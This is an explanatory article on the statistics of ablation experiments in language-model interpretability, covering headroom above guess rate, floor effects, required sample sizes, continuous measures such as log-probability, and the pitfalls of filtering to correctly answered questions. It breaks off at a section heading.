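# Can a mechanistic finding be trusted when the model is too weak for the task?

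## What an ablation experiment measures and why small models are used

An ablation experiment disables part of a language model's internal computation and compares the model's behaviour with and without that part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, use these experiments to find which parts an ability depends on.

Suppose a model with about 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, answers 12 of 100 hard questions correctly. A researcher removes one component and asks the same questions again, and the model answers 10 correctly. Did the component help the model answer hard questions?

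A model's baseline accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly before any ablation. Suppose a model has a baseline of 12% on 100 questions and gets two fewer right after a component is removed. The component may have contributed a little to the ability being tested. But the score could also fall by two because the removal did slight damage throughout the model, or because a couple of lucky guesses came out differently the second time. The model may even have lost five correct answers and gained three. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the result comes from the low baseline. The 88 questions the model already got wrong are little help because an ablation can't lower the score on them. Even if the component had been responsible for the whole ability, removing it could have lowered the score by only 12 points.

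### The parts of a model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are arranged in layers that run one after another. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each draw on earlier tokens in their own pattern. The second block processes each position separately.

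The residual stream connects the layers. It is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, that the model keeps at every token position. Each block reads the list and adds its output to those numbers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the residual stream to a memory or communication channel. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

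A list of activations is also a vector, or a point in a space with several thousand dimensions called activation space. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space. For example, adding more of the "Spanish" direction strengthens the concept of Spanish, and removing it suppresses the concept.

The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which is about −4.6 for a probability of 1% and −9.2 for 0.01%. It changes whenever the answer's probability does, while accuracy changes only when the right answer moves into or out of first place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends using at least one continuous measure like this, because accuracy can miss even a large effect.

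### Removing, reading and swapping

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the quantity that most ablation studies report as

Δ = P(model with component A ablated) − P(full model),

where P is some measure of performance. With accuracy as P, the opening example gives Δ = 10 − 12 = −2 points.

The formula doesn't specify what "ablated" means. Later layers use the component's output, so a researcher has to replace it with something. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average value over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input picked at random. Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm this can cause. In deletion, the model loses information that the component carried. In spoofing, the replacement value distorts what later layers compute, for instance by making them process the input as if it were a different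 one. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% of the harm of zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm of mean ablation, so most of what zero ablation measured there was spoofing. If our researcher used zeros, the two lost answers could easily have nothing to do with what the component normally does.

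Directional ablation is narrower. It leaves the component in place and removes one direction d (a vector of length 1) from the residual stream h:

h ← h − (h · d) d

In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the product h · d is 3 and the result is (0, 4). The operation removes whatever the model had stored along d and leaves the rest. Researchers often apply it at every layer, because a later layer can write the direction back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies it at all 80 layers of its model.

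In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers asked Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere cut accuracy by 38%, to 62%, which implies a baseline of 100%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. These random removals are a control ablation, which measures how much harm any interference with the model does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) mainly reports plain accuracy after an ablation, but for matched comparisons it also reports how much more accuracy is lost than after a random removal of matched size. A control that changes the model's text is much better evidence than one that leaves it untouched. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the random removal altered 42 of 50 responses in one half of the test and 44 of 50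 in the other, but the behaviour under study survived.

To choose a direction, researchers need a way to read the residual stream, and a tool for doing this is called a lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a given layer by a matrix that approximates the average effect of all the remaining layers, then scores every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring tokens are the ones that the layer's contents tend to make the model output, now or later. The older logit lens skips the matrix and decodes each layer as if it were the last, which works well in late layers and badly in early ones.

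*J-Space* applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. This is a two-hop question, which requires linking two facts through an unstated intermediate (the animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs). The logit lens finds "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens finds "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. Such a reading shows that the word can be recovered from the residual stream, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

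The intervention can be an ablation or a swap. In a swap, the researcher measures how much of the residual stream lies along each of two directions, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone. When Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, its answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce exactly that answer, so a successful swap is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy. Activation patching is a broader form of the same idea, in which the researcher gives a component the value it would have had on a different input.

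### What a fall in performance licenses

Researchers run ablations to support the argument that if a model could do a task and did worse once a component was removed, the ability depended on that component. This argument requires that the model had the ability to begin with and that its score could fall. One of these conditions can hold without the other.

Suppose the answer to 12 of the 100 questions is "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" to everything. Its baseline accuracy is 12%, even though it can't do multi-step reasoning. An ablation that makes it answer "London" to some of those 12 questions will lower the score. A researcher who concludes that the ablated component is for multi-step reasoning would be wrong, because the component only helps the model produce the answer "Paris".

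Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation. A component may raise the probability of the right answer from 0.01% to 1% while some other word always ranks first. Accuracy is then zero with or without the component, although removing it lowers the log-probability of the right answer from −4.6 to −9.2.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, turns the preconditions into a rule for choosing what to study. Under this rule, a model should generally perform well on both the task and the experiment's altered inputs for a mechanistic analysis to mean much.

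Even with a strong baseline, an ablation can give a null result because it failed to remove its target. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Each pass tends to rebuild the content ablated in the previous one, so the ablation has to cover every remaining pass. They also report a null result that disappeared when they removed ten directions instead of one. A null result in a weak model therefore has at least two explanations besides the ablated content being unimportant for the task: the score was already too low to fall, or the removal was incomplete.

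### Why researchers study models of this size

A stronger model is the obvious remedy for the problems weak baselines cause, but the first obstacle is getting access to its internal states, which an ablation requires. Companies that sell access to their best models mostly return only text, sometimes with probabilities. Models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, expose all their internal states, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains.

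Hardware limits are another reason to use small models. Google estimates that loading Gemma 4 E4B, one of its small open models, takes 17.9 GB of memory at the usual 16-bit precision and 4.5 GB in a compressed 4-bit form. The 31-billion-parameter model in the same family takes 69.9 GB at 16 bits. E4B's 16-bit weights fit on one high-end consumer graphics card, though the estimates cover only the weights and running the model takes more memory. Ablation studies also require many runs. Ablating each of E4B's 42 layers in turn on 100 questions takes 4,200 runs before any controls.

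Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, measured the result of these pressures in 184 interpretability papers. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models existed by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers are the reason. The 40% threshold is now dated because small models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the barriers remain for anyone without a cluster.

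The available tools also favor small models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal states into more interpretable features, for every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, which no university group is going to repeat for a model of its own choosing. For Gemma 4 E4B, a developer known as solarkyle has published a ready-to-load Jacobian lens in *jspace lenses*. The developer fitted it on 100 prompts, compared with the thousand in Anthropic's original work, so it may be less precise. The same collection has lenses for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but memory is again the limit for the larger ones.

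The "4B" in a model's name can refer to different parameter counts. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the E in "E4B" stands for "effective", and the model has 4.5 billion effective parameters, or 8 billion with its embeddings. The embeddings are large tables, including one for each layer, in which the model looks up a short list of numbers for every token. Another model in the family, 26B A4B, uses about 4 billion parameters for any one token but has 25.2 billion in total. A comparison between "a 4B model" and a larger one therefore depends on which count is used.

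### Weakness is relative to a task

None of this means that small models are weak in general. Mueller and colleagues tested four models on several tasks, without worked examples in the prompt. In the table, "Names" is the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "Science" is a set of easy four-option grade-school questions.

| Model | Parameters | Names | Addition | Subtraction | Science |
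|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | 71% | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 billion | 83% | 65% | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 99% | 37% | 29% | 73% |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 92% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

On names the largest model comes last. An ablation study of GPT-2 Small has plenty to work with on that task and nothing at all on addition. (Its 3% on science is far below the 25% that guessing would earn, presumably because it often fails to produce an option letter.)

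*Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows the same split within models of up to 8 billion parameters. Scores are near-perfect on a test that asks a model to find one planted item in a long text and repeat it. The two-hop test has only seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model reliably did better, even though the text contains all the information needed and the question takes only one extra step. On harder two-hop questions without a short list of possible answers, scores can be close to zero.

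E4B's results also vary widely between tests. Google DeepMind reports 76.6% on a multilingual version of MMLU, 42.5% on problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and 25.4% on a test of retrieval from very long documents. Those figures appear to come from runs in which the model could reason step by step in writing before it answered. In an ablation experiment, the model often has to answer immediately, and its baseline can then be much lower, so researchers have to measure that baseline on the same questions and in the same format as the ablation.

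## How low baseline accuracy limits what an ablation can show

A floor effect occurs when a score is so near its lowest possible value that further damage can't lower it. That value is about zero on open-ended questions. It is usually higher on multiple-choice questions, because a model with no relevant ability still gets some right by guessing. This guess rate is 25% with four options, so a model that scores 31% has about 6 points to lose. The difference between a model's baseline accuracy and the guess rate is its headroom.

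### The headroom formula

Suppose a mechanism in the model answers a share k of the questions, always correctly, and the model guesses on all the others at rate g. Its baseline accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g,

which rearranges to k = (a − g) / (1 − g). With a = 0.31 and g = 0.25, k is 0.08. The mechanism answers 8 questions in 100, and the other 23 correct answers are lucky guesses.

An ablation then disables the mechanism on a share d of the questions it used to answer. The model has to guess on these too, and a share g of the new guesses comes out right. Accuracy falls by

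dk(1 − g) = d(a − g).

The fall in accuracy depends on how much of the mechanism the ablation disables and how far above chance the model started. Disabling half the mechanism (d = 0.5) takes a model from 85% to 55%, an obvious drop, but takes a weaker model from 31% to 28%. Even disabling the weaker model's whole mechanism would lower its accuracy by only 6 points.

The formula treats every question as either known or blindly guessed, but models often do something in between, such as ruling out two of the four options. This simplification matters little. If the ablation makes the model guess blindly on a random share d of all questions, accuracy still falls by d(a − g) on average, and only the meaning of k changes.

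Two other assumptions matter more. First, the ablated model must still guess correctly at rate g. If it stops producing option letters, its accuracy can fall below g, even to zero, without any loss of the ability under study. Second, the model's errors must be guesses, because a model that consistently prefers the wrong answer can score below g even before ablation.

The formula also assumes that the ablation doesn't affect the other questions, but published results contradict this. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ablated a small set of directions that encode positions in a hierarchy. On questions about the common ancestor of two items, 51.52% of previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 72.73% after a random ablation. Removing the hierarchy directions also corrected some wrong answers. These gains offset the losses in the total score, so the score can fall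 only slightly even when the ablation changes many answers.

### How many questions a small drop needs

A 3-point drop is hard to tell from noise. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after the ablation, and each comes from its own set of questions, the number needed in each set (or "arm") is about

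n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The required n is about 3,600 for a fall from 31% to 28%, and about 33 for a fall from 85% to 55%. A drop ten times as large reduces n roughly a hundredfold because the formula divides by the square of the drop.

Ablation studies can do better than this by asking the same questions before and after. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Pairing helps because the difficulty of the questions no longer adds noise. Only the answers that change matter, and the formula becomes

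n = 7.85 × (s − δ²) / δ²,

where s is the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and δ is the net drop.

The benefit depends on what the ablation does to the guesses. If every lucky or unlucky guess stays as it was, the only changes are the 3% of questions that the weak model really lost, and about 250 questions are enough. But an ablation may disturb the model just enough to change its guesses. If it effectively redraws all of them, 37.5% of the answers change, nearly all for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, and the requirement goes back up to about 3,300. Even if it redraws only a tenth of the guesses, the researcher needs about 550 questions. The table gives the requirements for several baselines, with g = 0.25 and d = 0.5 throughout. (The smallest figures are rough, since the formulas rely on approximations that work best with many questions.)

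| Baseline accuracy | Share the mechanism answers | Drop in points | Unpaired, per arm | Paired, guesses unchanged | Paired, guesses redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8% | 3 | 3,600 | 250 | 3,300 |
| 40% | 20% | 7.5 | 640 | 97 | 520 |
| 55% | 40% | 15 | 170 | 45 | 120 |
| 85% | 80% | 30 | 33 | 18 | 25 |

The model's drop from 12 correct answers to 10 on 100 questions is weak evidence that the ablation had an effect. If the model lost five correct answers and gained three, eight answers changed, and eight tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as five to three about 73% of the time. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold with no gains, the model would have to lose at least six of its 12 correct answers.

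Ten versions each of 100 questions carry less information than 1,000 separate questions, because paraphrases aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when it estimates uncertainty. Even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026).

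Another possible remedy is to divide the drop by the headroom, which gives an estimate of d. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a similar correction for probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal states. Garg sets a floor, the score that simple inputs alone would allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input would allow, and reports the share of the gap that the probe recovers. In one test on small transformers, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but that share rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the new data contained less information to recover, while the network's internal states were no worse than before.

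The correction puts weak and strong models on one scale, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. With 1,000 unpaired questions per arm and a true d of 0.5, a typical 95% interval for d runs from 0.44 to 0.56 when baseline accuracy is 85%. When baseline accuracy is 31%, the interval runs from −0.17 to 1.17, even if the headroom is known exactly. An interval that wide can't rule out that the ablation did nothing or that it destroyed the whole mechanism.

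### GPT-2 at the floor and near the ceiling

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied the same ablations to a task that GPT-2 small almost always gets right and one that it can't do. In the first, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. It scored 99.5% on 200 examples. In the second, it has to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it scored 0.0% on 200 examples.

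No ablation can lower a score of 0.0%. Accuracy near the ceiling is a milder problem, because the model can become much less confident in the right word while still ranking it first. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats on copying (equivalent to a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats on arithmetic (about 0.06%).

Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn on half of the copying examples and selected the five whose removal did the most harm. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets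 reached 0.412 nats, so the selected heads clearly mattered on the copying task.

It is much less clear that they were specialised for copying. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and got 0.139 nats. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.274).

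The first run's figures imply that removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats. That is two-thirds of the effect on copying, even though the model never gives the correct sum. A researcher who had looked only at arithmetic could have reported the five heads as "arithmetic heads". General disruption is a more natural explanation, especially since four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which all later layers depend on. Huang replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which may have added to the disruption. Li and Janson found that most of the harm from zero ablation in this same model came from the distortion that the zeros caused.

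The experiment doesn't show that such tests always fail. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, accuracy was again 0.0% on arithmetic and 90.0% on copying, but the selected heads' effect was 0.492 nats larger on copying, and no random set matched that difference. Both models come from one family, so the contrast is weak evidence about models in general.

Huang also found an error in existing ablation code. The code zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had already mixed the heads together, so it did not remove individual heads. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with those of the correct method (0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. An error like this can produce a misleading null or positive result regardless of the model's ability.

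### What a continuous measure recovers

Log-probability avoids the floor only in the sense that it can always fall further. Probability is also continuous, but it can't go below zero, so the same drop in log-probability changes it less as it nears zero. A drop of 0.41 nats in log-probability lowers the probability of the correct copying answer from about 44% to 29%, but that of the correct sum only from about 0.06% to 0.04%. The second change would be invisible on a graph of probabilities.

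The harder problem is interpreting a drop in the right answer's probability, which can have many causes. Suppose the prompt is "7 + 5 =" and an ablation cuts the probability of "12" by a third. If it also cuts the probability of every other number by a third, the model has become less likely to continue with a number but no worse at addition. If "12" is the only number whose probability falls, the ablation has removed something that distinguished the right sum from the wrong ones.

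Comparing the right answer with plausible wrong answers of the same kind is therefore more informative than measuring the right answer's log-probability alone, because the comparison cancels any damage that affects all the candidates equally. It should include a control ablation, since random damage can also change the order of the candidates.

But this comparison can also have a floor. If the model gives "12" no more probability than "11" or "13" before the ablation, it has no preference for the right sum that the ablation could remove. A continuous measure therefore helps when the model has some ability that accuracy is too coarse to register, but not when it has none. Accuracy can be near the guess rate in either case.

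### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers studying how models improve with size had earlier disagreed about whether a flat accuracy score hides gradual progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

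In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

When baseline accuracy is low, scoring only whole answers can hide the damage an ablation does. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and a scorer accepts only a perfect answer. The expected score is then p⁵, which rises from 3% to 33% to 77% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. An ablation that lowers p from 0.95 to 0.85 cuts the score from 77% to 44%, while one that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts it from 3% to 1%. Both ablations reduce per-token accuracy by 10 percentage points, but a researcher who looked only at whole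 answers would probably call the second a null result.

Later work found that scoring explains only part of the pattern. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of data and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, models of all sizes scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option.

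Du and colleagues' results suggest that on some hard exams, a model below the threshold has no preference for the right option, so an ablation would have nothing to remove, whatever the measure. This is more worrying for ablation studies than the argument from 2023. If that argument held everywhere, a researcher with a weak model could switch to a continuous measure and find a fainter form of the ability.

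They also found that a continuous measure can improve without any gain in ability. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Suppose there are four options, and a model gives the right one 25% and one wrong one 75%, for a Brier score of 1.125. If it spreads its probability evenly over all four, the score improves to 0.75, although the right option still has 25%. An ablation that merely makes a model less confident could produce this change, and a researcher might mistake it for a gain in ability.

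In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed a multiple-choice score through each step of its calculation, in five model families and on twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct option among all possible tokens had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they measured the probability of the correct option relative to only the other listed options, about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship again, and using the Brier score didn't restore it.

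Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right option has a probability of 3% and its closest rival 2%. An ablation that halves both lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.69 nats but leaves accuracy unchanged. Another ablation might raise the rival to 4% and leave the right option at 3%. The model then gets the question wrong, although the log-probability of the right answer is unchanged. Since either measure can change while the other stays the same, a researcher who reports only one may miss the ablation's effect.

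*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during training. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour come from changes in the underlying mechanisms.

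### When accuracy is below chance

A model can also score below the guess rate, which makes the headroom formula give a negative number. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports this in small Pythia models. The task was again to complete a sentence about Mary and John, but here John hands something over, so his name appears twice and the correct continuation is "Mary". The test was which of the two names the model preferred, so the guess rate was 50%. Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, while it was steadily getting better at predicting ordinary text. By the end of training, it almost always chose the right name. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same model.

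According to the formula, disabling whatever causes the wrong preference should raise accuracy towards 50%. This fits well with an experiment in which Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" in the prompt with a third name, and accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%.

They also replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size, in a few early layers. They measured the effect as the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John". In the early model, this difference rose from −0.753 to +0.167, so random damage made the model prefer the right name on average. In the fully trained model, the same damage lowered it from +3.790 to −0.336.

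The effect of this ablation therefore reversed during training. A researcher with only the early model might conclude that the information at the second "John" hinders the task, although the mature model depends on it. Dahiya and Blondin traced the early model's preference for the wrong name to a real mechanism, a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name. The mature model has another head that suppresses this name, but early in training that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John".

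If the researchers had only counted how often the early model produced "Mary", the correct answer, they would have found an accuracy of almost zero and no sign that the model preferred the wrong name. On 98.67% of prompts, its most likely next word was neither name. "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. The experiment worked despite the low accuracy because it compared two specific answers and the model preferred one of them.

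The gap between "Mary" and "John" can close because "John" becomes less likely, without "Mary" gaining on any other word. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also checked whether the right name gained on an unrelated third name when they replaced the copying heads' outputs with averages from other prompts in four early models. The right name gained on the wrong one in all four models. It also gained on the third name in all four, but that gain was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two.

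A score exactly at the guess rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model answers questions with two options each, and is right on 80% of one half of the questions and 20% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the formula gives it no headroom. But an ablation could take both halves to 50%, destroying two strong preferences without changing the total. Breaking the baseline down by type of question would reveal these preferences before anyone runs an ablation.

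### Correlations that the floor creates

Items at the floor can also make a relationship look stronger than it is. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) looked for a way to predict when steering works. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream to push the model towards a chosen output. For 24 concept pairs, such as Europe and Asia, Billa measured how often the logit lens gave the right word at the best layer, and how far steering could raise a target word's probability. Across five models, the two measures correlated at 0.86 to 0.91.

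Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens found the right word less than 2% of the time for eight of the 24 pairs, and steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point for each of them. These pairs raise the correlation even if the lens's accuracy doesn't predict which of the remaining concepts will steer well.

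Billa acknowledges this and repeats the analysis with only the pairs on which the lens scored above 10%.

| Model | All controlled pairs | Pairs above 10% | Number above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

Much of the relationship disappears in two models but holds up well in the other three. Billa describes this as a difference between smaller and larger models, but Qwen-1.5B is the smallest of the five and has the highest correlation above the floor. There are also few pairs. With nine, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.9. Leaving out the low scores also narrows the range of the data, which tends to weaken a correlation even when the relationship is real. The reanalysis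 gives good reason to doubt the headline figure for Pythia and Gemma, but it can't show that the lens is a poor predictor for those models.

Ablating a component can reduce accuracy most on the topics a model knows best, even if the component doesn't specifically store expert knowledge. The drop on each topic is d(a − g), where a is baseline accuracy, g is the guess rate and d is the fraction of the mechanism that the ablation disables. If an ablation disables exactly half of the mechanism on each of 20 topics, the drop will still be larger on topics with higher baseline accuracy. The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between an easy task and a hard one. A better test would be to exclude topics near the guess rate and check whether the drop as a share of a − g still varies among the rest.

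## Testing only the questions the model already answers correctly

Researchers usually handle a weak baseline by discarding the questions the model gets wrong and running the ablation on the rest. In the opening example, the researcher would keep the 12 questions the model answered correctly. Baseline accuracy on those is 100% by construction, so the ablation can turn any of them from right to wrong. Some researchers apply the same idea to whole tasks and study a model only on tasks it does well.

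### Choosing tasks the model can do

Mueller and colleagues require a model to perform well on both a task and its altered inputs, but they don't say how well. They used a threshold of 75% accuracy, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on the benchmark.

The benchmark has four models and five main tasks, counting addition and subtraction as one task and easy and hard science questions as two. Of the 20 possible model-task pairs, 11 appear in the part of the benchmark on finding circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. Llama-3.1 8B appears on all five tasks, Gemma-2 2B on three, Qwen-2.5 0.5B on two and GPT-2 Small on one. Only one task, completing sentences about Mary and John, allows a comparison of all four models.

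Llama is included even though it got only 71% of those sentences right when it could generate any text. Mueller and colleagues also scored the models by which of the listed answers they gave the highest probability, and all four got 100%. Llama always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but it often generated some other word. The same change of scoring raises GPT-2 Small from 3% to 23% on easy science questions, which is still no better than guessing. Whether a model counts as competent can therefore depend on the scoring method, and a researcher should filter questions with the same method that the ablation will use.

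A 75% threshold also lets through more lucky guesses when a task has fewer answer options. By the headroom formula, a model that scores 75% with four options can answer about 67% of the questions without guessing, so one in nine of its correct answers is a lucky guess. With two options, it can answer only 50% without guessing, and one in three of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

The requirement about altered inputs is harder to meet. One task states an object's color and then asks for it, with four options labeled A to D. Qwen answered every such question correctly, but only 52% of them when random letters replaced the usual labels. On easy science questions, the same change lowered Gemma's accuracy from 79% to 57%. Both model-task pairs stayed in the benchmark. In the part of the benchmark that looks for specific variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues therefore drop every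 example on which the model gets either the original or the altered input wrong. For Gemma on science questions with random letters, that leaves between 36% and 57% of the examples, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

Passing the filter doesn't guarantee a finding. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. In Gemma, which gets 65% of additions right, the search did no better than chance, even though they had removed the examples it got wrong. In Llama, which gets 96% right, they found only faint signs. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that their methods can't detect. (Gemma also reads numbers one digit at a time, while Llama reads them whole.)

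### A smaller and easier set of questions

Filtering can leave very few questions. Suppose 12 correct answers survive and an ablation breaks none of them. The exact binomial 95% interval for the share of such answers it breaks runs from 0% to 26%, so the ablation could break a quarter of them in general and still break none of these 12. If it breaks six of the 12, the interval runs from 21% to 79%. A model that answers 12% of questions correctly needs about 830 questions to supply 100 correct answers.

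The questions a model answers correctly also aren't a random sample. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model answers two-hop questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The intended route goes through France, the bridge. But "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together so often in ordinary text that a model can get from one to the other without representing France. A weak model will get many questions like this right and fail on those that need the bridge. When the researcher then removes the "France" direction, the answer stays the same. This looks like evidence that the model doesn't use bridges in two-hop reasoning, but it only shows that the model doesn't need them for questions with this kind of shortcut.

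It helps to check for shortcuts before the ablation, either by deleting the part of the question that makes the second hop necessary and seeing whether the model still gives the same answer, or by checking whether it gives that answer to many unrelated questions. Removing the questions that the model appears to answer by a shortcut shrinks the sample further, and with a weak model there may be none left.

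Even a clean result applies only to the kind of question the model already answers correctly. A component that matters for the easiest 12% of a test may or may not matter for the other 88%, where the model might fail because that same component doesn't work well enough. Mueller and colleagues say their benchmark could be extended to explain when models fail.

### Lucky answers pass the filter

Suppose a model samples its answers, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and has a 20% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. About 20 questions pass the filter. If the researcher reruns those 20 without any ablation, the model gets only about four right, because its chance on each is still 20%. If the researcher ran an ablation instead, accuracy would fall from 100% to about 20% even if the ablation had no effect, and the researcher could easily attribute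 the whole drop to the ablation.

The model has not changed. It would now get about 16 of the 80 discarded questions right, so its total is still about 20. The filter hides these gains because it keeps only the questions the model first answered correctly, and the score on those can only fall. This apparent decline is an example of regression to the mean.

The problem is much worse in weak models. In the previous section's four-option example, lucky guesses account for 23 of every 31 correct answers from the model that scored 31%, but only 5 of every 85 from the model that scored 85%. The table shows the share of its surviving correct answers that each model loses in three situations.

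| What the ablation does | 31% baseline | 85% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the whole mechanism, leaves guesses as they were | 19% | 71% |
| Leaves the mechanism alone, redraws all guesses | 56% | 4% |
| Disables the whole mechanism and redraws all guesses | 75% | 75% |

In the weaker model, an ablation that never touches the mechanism makes 56% of the previously correct answers wrong, while one that cleanly removes the mechanism makes only 19% wrong. A researcher who didn't know that some of the correct answers were guesses would conclude that the first ablation had removed the important part. The last row is also misleading, because the two models look equally damaged even though most of the answers the weaker model lost were guesses.

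### Why greedy decoding doesn't remove the luck

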